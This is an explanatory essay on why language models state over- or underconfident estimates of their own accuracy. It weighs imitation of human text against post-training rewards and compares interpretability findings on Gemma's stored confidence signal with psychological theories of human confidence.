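Xu and colleagues told three models to play an expert in the subject, a layman or a randomly chosen person, and to estimate how many of ten questions they could answer. All three models gave higher estimates as experts and lower ones as laymen, but their accuracy stayed about the same.

To measure the effect, Xu and colleagues subtracted a model's overconfidence as itself from its overconfidence in the role. Suppose a model gets six out of ten right in every role, and estimates seven as itself, nine as an expert and four as a layman. Its score is (9 − 6) − (7 − 6) = +2 for the expert and (4 − 6) − (7 − 6) = −3 for the layman. Xu and colleagues call a positive score overplacement, but Moore and Healy use that term for rating yourself too high compared with others, and rating an imaginary expert too high is closer to the opposite.

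A low estimate can be reasonable for a layman, because a real layman would get fewer questions right. The model's estimate is too low because it imitates a layman's confidence while still answering more accurately than a layman would.

Xu and colleagues also varied the race, gender and age of the person the model was playing. Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 underestimated their scores in all these roles, and by more when they played women, people aged 18 to 24 or people over 55. GPT-4o's estimates hardly changed. The evidence on race is less clear, because Xu and colleagues describe the Asian role as more confident than the others in their introduction, but in their conclusion they list it among the roles that make models underconfident.

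The claim that roles leave accuracy unchanged holds better for some models than for others. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compared accuracy with and without ten roles on questions about one culture. Frontier models changed by at most 0.8 percentage points, but Llama 3.1 8B gained 10.4. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) found that assigning the role of a negatively described student lowered the token probability of the correct answer by only 0.0027 on average. Roles thus often have little effect on accuracy, but researchers need to check this for each model.

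Imitation explains why a model's estimates depend on the role it is given, because people write differently about experts and laymen. Noise in the estimates doesn't explain this, but a mechanism that models share with people could. In Moore and Healy's theory, a person's estimate of their quiz score combines what they expected beforehand with how the quiz felt. Suppose an expert expects eight correct answers and a layman expects three. If each gives that expectation a weight of 0.6 and a gut feeling of five a weight of 0.4, their estimates are 6.8 and 3.8. The gap between them shrinks from five questions before the quiz to three after it.

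Xu and colleagues asked for estimates without having the model answer in the same request, which is when the expectation would affect the estimates most. A better test would be to ask again after the model had answered. If the gap between the roles' estimates stayed the same, the model would probably be acting out the roles, whereas a smaller gap would mean it was taking some account of how it had done on the questions.

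A model's stated confidence can change even when the prompt doesn't give it a role. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) added cues about attitude to prompts for three small models on eight tasks. The cues raised the models' stated confidence and weakened its correlation with their token probabilities. Telling the models to make their stated confidence reflect those probabilities had no significant effect. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes related research in which phrases such as "I'm sure" in a prompt lowered models' accuracy, and interprets the findings as a sign that models mimic the language of their training text.

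### Tracing confidence to the training text

More direct evidence of imitation would come from the training text itself. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked for it with a method they call TracVC. They mainly used OLMo models, whose developers publish the training data. The method has four steps:

1. The model answers a question, and a second prompt asks for the probability that the answer is correct.
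2. A keyword search finds ten training examples that resemble the question and answer ("content examples") and ten that resemble the confidence prompt and the stated confidence ("confidence examples").
3. The researchers estimate how much each example influenced the model. They compute a gradient for the example, which describes how small changes to the numbers representing its tokens would make the text more or less probable to the model. They do the same for the whole exchange from the first step. The influence score is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. A score near 1 suggests that learning from the example would also have made the exchange more probable, and a score near 0 suggests that the two are unrelated.
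4. They compare every content example with every confidence example, which makes 100 pairs for each question. The content-over-confidence ratio is the number of pairs in which the content example has the higher score, divided by the number in which the confidence example does.

A ratio below 1 means that general text about confidence had more influence than text about the subject of the question. A model that copies set phrases should have a low ratio.

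Over five sets of questions, the content example won 44% of the pairs for OLMo2-13B (a ratio of 0.78), 59% for OLMo2-7B (1.42) and 54% for the older OLMo-7B (1.16). None of the three was far from an even split. Confidence examples won more of the pairs only for OLMo2-13B, the largest model, and even there the content examples had the higher *average* influence.

Xia and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to superficial features of text, but only one of these three models has more than 7 billion parameters. They acknowledge that a keyword search misses relevant text that uses different words, that one example can be about both the subject and confidence, and that individual influence scores are noisy. They didn't compare their scores with those from other influence methods.

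A bigger doubt comes from one of Xia and colleagues' own checks, in which they removed the stated confidence from the exchange, recomputed the gradients and got nearly the same ratios (0.75, 1.41 and 1.17). They take this as evidence that the method is robust. But the stated confidence is only a few tokens at the end of the exchange, so the gradients may mostly reflect the question, the answer and the prompt. A result that barely changes when the stated confidence is removed is weak evidence of where that confidence came from.

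A low ratio also wouldn't show that imitation causes overconfidence. An example that taught the model to write a probability as "0.8" would count as a confidence example, even if the model then used the format perfectly.

### Imitation or reward

A model could also sound sure because post-training rewarded it for sounding sure, regardless of how people write. Developers would then have to change what they reward, whereas they could address imitation by changing the training text.

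OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 found that the pre-trained model's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions agreed fairly well with its accuracy, and that post-training made the agreement worse. Van Duijn and colleagues, citing 2025 research by Leng and colleagues, suggest that one possible reason is that reward models, which stand in for human raters during training, tend to favor confident answers.

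Newer research on open models has also found that calibration worsens after post-training. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compared several models before and after post-training on 22,267 factual questions. Expected calibration error, based on token probabilities, rose from 0.017 to 0.264 for Mistral-Nemo-12B and from 0.018 to 0.262 for Llama 3.1 8B. Before post-training, high-confidence errors were rare, with 38 to 104 per model.

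Rewards can make token probabilities too high even if nobody prefers a confident tone. Suppose a model can't tell ten questions apart, and the answer is A for seven of them and B for three. Let *p* be the probability it gives to A. In pre-training, the model's average score is

0.7 × ln(*p*) + 0.3 × ln(1 − *p*)

which is highest when *p* is 0.7, so the model learns the right probability. If training instead pays one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, the average reward is

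0.7 × *p* + 0.3 × (1 − *p*) = 0.3 + 0.4 × *p*

which is highest when *p* is 1. The model would then always answer A, with a token probability of 100% and an accuracy of 70%.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model became well calibrated when researchers trained it to reproduce example answers, but overconfident when they trained it with rewards or preferences. *BaseCal* (2026), however, cites evidence that both kinds of post-training cause overconfidence. One possible reason for the difference is that example answers are usually definite, even on subjects the model knows little about, so reproducing them can teach the model to answer definitely when it shouldn't.

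These results all concern token probabilities. A reward for right answers doesn't directly affect stated confidence, because a right answer earns the same point whether the model adds "60%" or "95%". *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues in which post-trained models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities.

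Scoring rules can also discourage models from admitting ignorance. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. This rewards guessing, but it doesn't reward a model for claiming to be 95% sure of the guess.

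Imitation does not easily explain why models are so much more overconfident than people. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, people were overconfident by 4 points and models by 15 to 60 points. If models only wrote what people would say about the same questions, they should have been about as overconfident as people.

People who write an answer aren't a random sample of people. Suppose 100 people see a question on an internet forum. Twenty are 95% sure of the answer, and eighty are 40% sure. Their average confidence is 51%, but if only the first twenty reply, the replies will express 95% confidence. A model that learned to write like the people who reply would sound 95% sure even when its answers were no more accurate than those the other eighty would have given. Imitating text could therefore make a model more overconfident than imitating people in general would.

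Researchers could separate the two causes by measuring one model's stated confidence at every stage of its training. This is practical with the OLMo models, because their developers publish versions from different stages. If a pre-trained model already states too much confidence when examples in the prompt show it the format, rewards can't be the cause. The examples should include both low and high confidence, since the model could otherwise just copy them. If stated confidence jumps when preference training begins, while accuracy stays the same, the preferences are the likely cause.

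### A model that has read nothing about confidence

If developers removed all talk of confidence from a model's training text, including "probably", "I'm certain" and forecasts with percentages, the model wouldn't understand a request for its confidence. Researchers would first have to teach it a scale.

*ConfTuner* (2025) describes a way to teach models what confidence numbers mean by using their own record of right and wrong answers. The training uses the probability a model gives to each possible confidence number and penalizes the model for favoring numbers that don't fit the results. Suppose the penalty is the squared error and the model has a two-thirds chance of being right. The average penalty is 0.22 for answering 67% and 0.30 for answering 95%, so the model learns to answer 67%. ConfTuner starts from ordinary models that were trained on a lot of text about confidence, but researchers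 could use the same method with twenty invented symbols in place of percentages, training the model on some subjects and testing it on others.

If imitation causes the human patterns, they should disappear. The model shouldn't favor any levels of confidence beyond those it learned from the training questions, and playing a layman shouldn't lower the confidence it states. Any overconfidence on the new subjects would need another explanation.

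The statistical explanation predicts that the hard-easy effect will remain if the model's confidence follows its accuracy imperfectly on the new subjects. The shared-mechanism explanation also predicts that the effect will remain, so this result would count against imitation but would not distinguish between the other two explanations. A more discriminating test would use a pattern that depends on the proposed mechanism. For example, if models and people both base their confidence on how strongly other answers compete, a tempting second answer should lower the model's confidence even when its accuracy is unchanged.

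A weakness of the experiment is that removing statements of confidence wouldn't remove the effect of people's decisions about when to write. The forum would still contain answers from the twenty people who felt sure and nothing from the other eighty. A model could learn from this text to answer every question directly, without having seen any statements of confidence.

### Questions that are hard for people and easy for models

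Suppose a model gets 90% of the questions right in each of two sets, but people get 80% right in one set and 30% in the other. If the model imitates what people write about such questions, it should be less confident on the set that people find harder. According to the other two explanations, it should be about equally confident on both, because its own accuracy is the same.

Michael and colleagues' results allow a rough version of this comparison. Four of their models did about equally well on logic problems from the LSAT, the law school admission test, and reading questions from the SAT, the college admission test.

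| Model | LSAT logic: accuracy / confidence | SAT reading: accuracy / confidence |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97% / 82% | 98% / 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% / 98% | 99% / 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 97% | 99% / 89% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% / 100% | 94% / 87% |

All four models were more confident on the LSAT. If people find those problems harder, as seems likely, this is the opposite of what we would expect if the models were imitating human confidence. A model can check its answer to a logic problem against the rules, while choosing the best interpretation of a passage takes more judgment. This difference may affect its confidence more than a question's reputation for difficulty does. However, the study has no human scores for either test, and only 86 LSAT problems remained after Michael and colleagues removed unusable responses.

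Xu and colleagues' answer-free estimates are weak evidence for the opposite. Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 did slightly better on college biology than on high-school biology. If they underestimated themselves on both, as their results on easy questions suggest, their calibration errors imply that their estimates were about 5 points lower on the college questions, even though they did better on them. They may have judged difficulty by how advanced the questions looked. By the same calculation, GPT-4o's estimates were about 3 points higher on the college questions.

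The difference may arise because Xu and colleagues asked models for estimates without answers, while Michael and colleagues had models work through each question first. A model that hasn't tried a question may have to base its estimate mostly on how hard such questions usually are for people.

If models' confidence after answering mostly followed how difficult people find the questions, it should also correlate with people's confidence. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, the correlation was only 0.08. Noise in individual people's ratings lowers any such correlation, but a value this low is still hard to explain if models were copying people's sense of difficulty.

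GRACE, a 2025 benchmark by Yoo Yeon Sung and colleagues for comparing models' calibration with people's, varies a question's difficulty by changing how much context it provides. Michael and colleagues object that nobody knows in advance how much each piece of context will help. That matters less for this test, because researchers could measure separately how much each piece helped people and how much it helped a model. They could then compare the model's confidence on versions of the questions that were equally hard for the model but differed in difficulty for people.

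### What imitation leaves open

Imitation is the best available explanation for models' preference for round numbers, and a good one for how their confidence changes with role and tone. It may also explain part of their overconfidence, but post-training rewards could contribute too, and the evidence doesn't yet show how much each matters. Imitation isn't needed to explain the hard-easy effect, which can arise simply because a model's confidence only partly tracks the difficulty of the questions.

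Resolution, meaning how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, is harder to explain by imitation. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper that argues for a different kind of model, claims that language models have learned how people express confidence but not how often those people are right. A model that had learned only the expressions could still show some resolution, because people write more confidently about well-known facts, and models also get those facts right more often.

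If a model only imitates how confident people sound about a subject or a level of difficulty, its confidence shouldn't depend on which answer it gives to the same question. Suppose a model answers one question 100 times, with some randomness, and gets it right 60 times. The subject is the same every time, and so is how hard people find the question. If the model is still more confident in the 60 right answers than in the 40 wrong ones, and people find the wrong answers just as plausible, then it must be using some information about its own answers.

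## Whether models and people compute confidence in similar ways

A model and a person might both use information about their own answers to judge them, and still do it quite differently. The claim that they share a mechanism could mean any of these:

- They estimate the same quantity, such as the probability that an answer is right.
- They estimate it by the same procedure, such as thinking of several candidate answers and checking whether they agree.
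- The same kind of physical process carries out the procedure.

Two people can estimate the same quantity, such as the number of marbles in a jar, by different procedures. One might weigh the jar while the other counts one layer and multiplies by the number of layers. If both count a layer and multiply, but one does it in her head and the other uses a calculator, they share the procedure but not the physical process.

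Brains are made of living cells that exchange electrical and chemical signals, whereas transformers, the type of network behind current language models, multiply large tables of numbers on computer chips. Any similarity in how they compute confidence must therefore be in the quantity they compute or the procedure they use. To look for such a similarity, researchers first need a theory of how people compute confidence, and psychologists have several.

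### First-order and second-order accounts

Suppose someone watches a cloud of moving dots and has to say whether they are drifting left or right. In a first-order account, the direction of a single internal signal determines her choice, and its strength determines her confidence.

If her confidence came only from the signal behind her choice, it could never fall below 50%, because a signal that favored "left" would have made her answer "left". But people often realize, moments after pressing a button, that they pressed the wrong one. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, explain this with a second-order account, in which the person judges her choice using a second sample of evidence, similar but not identical to the one behind the choice. She also considers what she chose, because it is a clue to evidence she can no longer inspect.

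For example, suppose she is right 84% of the time, left and right are equally common, and she has just answered "right". Her choice alone makes "right" 0.84 / 0.16, or 5.25, times as likely as "left". But a second, independent sample makes "left" 20 times as likely as "right". Combining the two gives odds of 5.25 to 20 for "right", so her confidence in her answer is 21%, and she should conclude that she probably made a mistake.

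A simpler explanation for how people notice errors is that they keep gathering evidence after they choose. The second-order account adds that the choice itself should inform the confidence judgment. Fleming and Daw therefore predicted that people's confidence would separate right from wrong answers better if they gave it after choosing than if they gave it before. After running their simulations, they came across a published experiment with anagrams that had found this. There is also evidence that choices and confidence judgments use different information. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* describes an earlier experiment by the same team in which the stimulus features that affected people's choices differed from those that affected how well they judged those choices.

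The second-order account is less helpful for explaining over- and underconfidence. In Fleming and Daw's simulations, a person who misjudges how noisy her evidence is can become overconfident or underconfident, depending on the misjudgment. The theory can accommodate either error but doesn't predict one in particular.

### Koriat's self-consistency model

Koriat (2012), in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, proposes a more specific procedure for questions with two options. A person calls to mind a small sample of considerations, which can be facts, associations or images, and each one favors one of the options. She picks the option that more of them favor, and the larger the majority, the more confident she is. Koriat tentatively assumes a sample of about seven.

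Suppose a quiz asks whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra, and 70% of the considerations that might come to mind favor Sydney. If each person samples seven considerations and chooses the answer most of them favor, 87% of people will choose Sydney. Their confidence is the share of their sample that favors their answer, which averages 74%. People choose Canberra only when they draw an unusual sample, and those samples tend to be nearly evenly split, so their confidence averages only 61%. The people who answer correctly are therefore less confident than the people who answer incorrectly.

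The theory's distinctive prediction is that confidence follows the popular answer, whether or not it is correct. Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, tested this with general-knowledge questions, many chosen because they mislead people. The average gamma correlation between confidence and correctness was +0.47 on questions that most of the 41 participants got right and −0.24 on questions that most of them got wrong. Koriat found the same reversal when people compared the lengths of lines and when they guessed the meanings of words in unfamiliar languages.

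Koriat's model could also explain overconfidence. If he is right, people's confidence measures how reliably they would give the same answer again, but researchers compare it with whether the answer is true. Since people can reliably repeat a wrong answer, their confidence will tend to look too high. Koriat found that on 36 of the general-knowledge questions, participants' confidence was 12.4 percentage points higher than their accuracy. It was 6.8 points higher than the share of other participants who gave the same answer, and 12.8 points lower than the rate at which people repeated their own answer the second time. The 12.4-point gap isn't typical of people in general, because so many of the questions were misleading, but the model predicts the drop from one comparison to the next.

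### Testing Koriat's prediction in models

If a model answers one question 100 times and is more confident in its 60 right answers than in its 40 wrong ones, it might be able to tell which are right. Koriat's theory instead attributes the higher confidence to the 60 answers being the majority. Questions that the model gets wrong in 60 of 100 attempts can distinguish the two explanations. If the model is more confident in the 60 wrong answers, its confidence follows consistency. If it is more confident in the 40 right ones, it must have better information than consistency.

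Models can give the same wrong answer repeatedly on many questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) measured how often a model's repeated answers agreed and whether the majority answer was correct. The correlation was positive in all twelve comparisons but never above 0.6. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it was only 0.20 for gpt-4.1, even though that model had the highest average consistency, at 0.89. When at least 80% of gpt-4.1's answers agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time.

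These results show that models are often consistently wrong, but not that their stated confidence rises when they are. The trivia experiment by Meyer and colleagues comes closer to testing this because it measured both consistency and stated confidence. Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers very well, with ROC areas of 0.96 for one model and 0.94 for the other. Agreement with three extra answers, the measure of consistency, had areas of 0.77 and 0.79. Combining the two measures brought no reliable improvement. If stated confidence only reflected consistency, it shouldn't beat consistency by this much. But three extra answers are a crude measure of consistency, and each model made fewer than ten errors, so this is only weak evidence against Koriat's procedure.

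Earlier models were also bad at judging their own consistency when asked about it directly. *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (Bartsch, 2023) tested OpenAI's models of the time on number sequences that could continue in more than one way. The models' average consistency was between 67% and 82%, but they both overestimated and underestimated it. That doesn't rule out Koriat's procedure either, since he doesn't claim that people know they are estimating consistency.

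Steyvers and Peters see a similarity between Koriat's theory and the practice of measuring a model's confidence by asking it the same question repeatedly. The two are similar, but it is researchers who compare the repeated answers, and the model normally sees none of them when it states its confidence. To follow Koriat's procedure, a model would have to compare candidate answers within a single run. It may have the information it needs, because Bartsch found that even very consistent models usually gave substantial probability to alternative answers.

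### Where Gemma's stated confidence comes from

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked inside a language model for the source of its stated confidence. They mainly used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, where the researchers also work. The prompt contains, in order, a trivia question, the answer Gemma gave earlier, a line break, instructions to choose one of ten confidence labels, and a colon. Gemma writes its label after the colon.

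Gemma could compute its confidence at the colon, just before stating it, or compute it earlier and store the result. The line break after the answer is a good place to look for a stored result. A transformer's computations at each token can use only that token and earlier ones, so at the line break Gemma has processed the question and the answer but not the request for its confidence.

At every token, each of Gemma's 62 layers produces a list of 5,376 numbers called *activations*. Kumaran and colleagues ran six kinds of experiment on them.

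In a steering experiment, researchers took the 25 answers in which Gemma was most confident and the 25 in which it was least confident, and subtracted the average activations of the second group from those of the first. All 50 answers were correct, so the difference couldn't simply represent correctness. Adding it to the activations at the line break raised Gemma's stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered it, with the strongest effect in layers 21 to 25. Steering also worked at the colon, but in later layers (30 to 35), and had no effect at the token right after the line break.

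In a patching experiment, replacing the tokens of the answer with averages from other questions sent Gemma's confidence down to the lowest label. Restoring the original activations at a single position in layer 25 alone brought back about 24% of the lost confidence when that position was the line break, and none when it was the next token.

The noising experiment left the answer intact but replaced Gemma's activations at the line break with their average over 100 other answers. This partly disrupted Gemma's choice of label, which suggests that it normally uses the information stored there.

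Researchers took Gemma's activations at the line break from a question on which it had low confidence and inserted them into one on which it had high confidence. Its stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. The opposite swap raised it. Because any swap could disrupt the model, they also swapped activations between questions with similar confidence and found no comparable shift.

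A transformer moves information between tokens by attention, which researchers can switch off for chosen pairs of tokens. When Kumaran and colleagues prevented the colon from drawing on the question and answer, about 10% of the labels changed, no more than when they blocked an irrelevant token. The model therefore doesn't seem to assess the answer from scratch at the colon. With a shortened prompt, preventing the colon from drawing on the line break changed about 21% of the labels. With the full prompt, the same block had no effect, possibly because the hundred or so tokens of instructions between the two also passed the information along. Preventing the line break from drawing on the answer changed about 20% of the labels, and did so in earlier layers.

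**Probing.** They tested how well a linear formula could predict Gemma's stated confidence from different kinds of information. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities, such as their average and their minimum, together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence. The line-break activations explained *another 38%*. (That figure depends on how the formula is fitted. In a separate analysis, the activations explained about 75% in total.)

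Kumaran and colleagues conclude that Gemma automatically evaluates its answer, stores the result at the line break, and retrieves it when asked for its confidence. They consider this process second-order because the stored result contains much more information than the token probabilities. When they intervened at the token just before the answer, where Gemma computes the answer's first word, its confidence did not change.

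The main results were similar in Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model. In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing before it answers, patching and swapping also worked, but noising the line break had no effect. Information about Magistral's confidence built up during its written reasoning, so the model could probably recover it from there.

### What the stored signal might be

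The interventions are good evidence that the line break holds something that affects Gemma's stated confidence, but weaker evidence that this is a sophisticated evaluation. The token probabilities separated Gemma's right and wrong answers slightly better than its stated confidence did, with ROC areas of 0.75 and 0.71, so whatever else goes into the stated confidence didn't make it more accurate overall. The extra 38% may partly reflect a real assessment of the answer and partly reflect habits, such as choosing higher labels for certain subjects.

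It is also less clear that Gemma evaluates its answer while writing it. In the main experiments, Gemma rated an answer it had given in an earlier exchange. Kumaran and colleagues argue that the activations would be identical if Gemma had just written the answer, but this holds only if the preceding text is identical too. Their rating prompt begins with a statement that Gemma will see a question and an answer it previously provided, which might itself encourage Gemma to assess the answer. The original prompt began with instructions about confidence. A better test would be to check for the same signal when Gemma answers an ordinary question and nothing before the answer mentions confidence or review.

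The three models are also fairly small, with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The main prompts told Gemma not to reason before rating its answer, whereas many current models reason at length. The Magistral results suggest that a stored signal still exists in such models but matters less, because the reasoning contains much of the same information.

Even if models learned this evaluation from human text, they may not have learned it by imitating how people talk about confidence. The text after a question and its answer often shows whether the answer was right. A teacher writes "Correct", or another forum user writes "No, it's Canberra". Assessing every answer as soon as it ends would help a model predict that text, so the model could have learned a procedure somewhat like a person's. Xia and colleagues' attempt to trace stated confidence to the training text can't show whether this happened. Researchers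 could look for the line-break signal in a model that has had only pre-training, and check whether the signal predicts the replies to which the model gives a high probability after an answer.

### Noticing errors

A second-order evaluation should help a model notice its own mistakes. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma its answers to 7,227 trivia questions, asked whether each was correct, and then asked for another answer. Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones, so it noticed about a third of its errors. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% on the second attempt.

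The researchers argue that a first-order system could never decide that its own answer was wrong, because it always gives the answer that its signal favors. This is true when there are two options, as with the moving dots, but not for open-ended trivia. A model might give its best answer a probability of 30% and spread the other 70% over dozens of alternatives. The 30% alone would then be enough to conclude that the answer is probably wrong.

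Better evidence comes from which errors Gemma noticed. Token probabilities were useless for predicting which of its wrong answers it would reject (ROC area 0.48). Its stated confidence was a much better predictor (0.74), and the line-break activations were better still (0.89 to 0.96, depending on the analysis). The activations also weakly predicted whether Gemma would replace a wrong answer with a right one (0.61), which its stated confidence didn't. Kumaran and colleagues compare this to someone who can't recall a name but can recognize that a suggested name is wrong.

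Gemma also holds this information outside the line break, since removing the line break's activations had no effect on how well it detected errors. Removing the activations at the last token of the answer had a large effect, and in some layers removing both sets had a larger effect. Both places may hold the same evaluation, but the last token also represents the answer itself, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from losing the evaluation.

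### Access to one's own thoughts

Before these experiments, Steyvers and Peters had suggested that second-order evaluation was a likely difference between people and models. They thought a model might not assess its answer separately unless a prompt asked it to. The line-break results are evidence against this, at least for the three models tested.

Steyvers and Peters also list several similarities. Models interpret phrases such as "likely" and "almost certainly" roughly as people do on average, and training can improve both people's and models' confidence judgments. These similarities are weak evidence that models and people compute confidence in similar ways, because a model could learn what "likely" means from text, and feedback can improve almost any kind of estimate.

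Privileged access would be a more interesting similarity. Psychologists generally think people can observe their own thoughts in a way they can't observe anyone else's. Steyvers and Peters cite a 2024 study by Binder and colleagues in which models predicted their own behavior better than another model's. They also cite a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues in which models described habits they had picked up in training, although no training text described them.

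Other evidence suggests that models and people compute confidence differently. Steyvers and Peters cite research in which models were worse than people at separating a speaker's beliefs from their own. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma rejected wrong answers it hadn't written, even plausible ones, more reliably than its own mistakes. This suggests that Gemma mainly evaluates whether an answer fits a question, which doesn't require knowing how the answer came about. It doesn't show that Gemma has worse access to its own answers, because its own mistakes are by definition the wrong answers it found most convincing.

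In Fleming and Daw's theory, this wouldn't make Gemma very different from a person. They propose that people judge their own choices by the same calculation they would use to judge someone else's, and that the main difference is that a person's second sample of evidence is usually more closely related to her own choice than to another person's. To test for privileged access in confidence judgments, researchers could have two equally able models each rate both models' answers, without labels showing whose they were. If each model rated its own answers more accurately than the other model did, it would have some information that the answers don't contain.

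Steyvers and Peters also list a difference in how general the ability is. People seem to use some of the same processes to judge their perceptions, memories and reasoning, and other processes that are specific to each. Gemma's results are compatible with a similar mixture. Its signal for noticing errors on trivia questions partly carried over to judging whether one sentence follows from another, but its signal for whether a correction would succeed didn't.

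Koriat's theory also explains why response time is a useful cue for people. A person decides faster when the considerations agree, so speed is a sign of consistency. A transformer, however, does about the same amount of computation for each token, whether the question is easy or hard.

### The four patterns

The best-supported similarity is that people and at least some models seem to evaluate an answer using information other than the signal that produced it. There is much less evidence that they share the details of the procedure, such as sampling considerations and counting how many support an answer. People may be estimating how reliably they would give an answer, as Koriat thinks, but existing experiments don't show whether models estimate the same quantity.

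Even if people and language models both used a second-order procedure to compute confidence, that wouldn't by itself explain overconfidence, because Fleming and Daw's model can produce underconfidence as well. Koriat's theory is a better candidate. If gpt-4.1 reported its consistency on GPQA as its confidence, its average confidence would be 89%, and it would be very overconfident. But this explanation would first need evidence that language models' stated confidence rises with consistency even when the consistent answer is wrong.

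The line-break signal could be used to find where the *hard-easy effect* arises, but none of the experiments measured how the signal changes with difficulty. If the signal falls as much as accuracy does on harder questions while the label Gemma chooses hardly changes, the effect comes from how Gemma turns the signal into words. That would fit imitation better than a shared way of judging answers. If the signal hardly changes, the effect comes from how Gemma evaluates its answers, and comparing this evaluation with theories of human confidence would make more sense.

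The experiments don't test the *Dunning-Kruger pattern*, which would require many models of different abilities. A model that stored an evaluation of every answer could in principle *revise its estimate after a task* by combining those evaluations into a total score. But most of the chatbots that Cash and colleagues tested didn't reliably improve their estimates after doing the task. They may not have stored such evaluations, may not have combined them, or may have rated their answers too highly to begin with. Researchers could distinguish these explanations in an open model by adding up the signals stored after each answer and comparing the total with both the model's estimate and its actual score.
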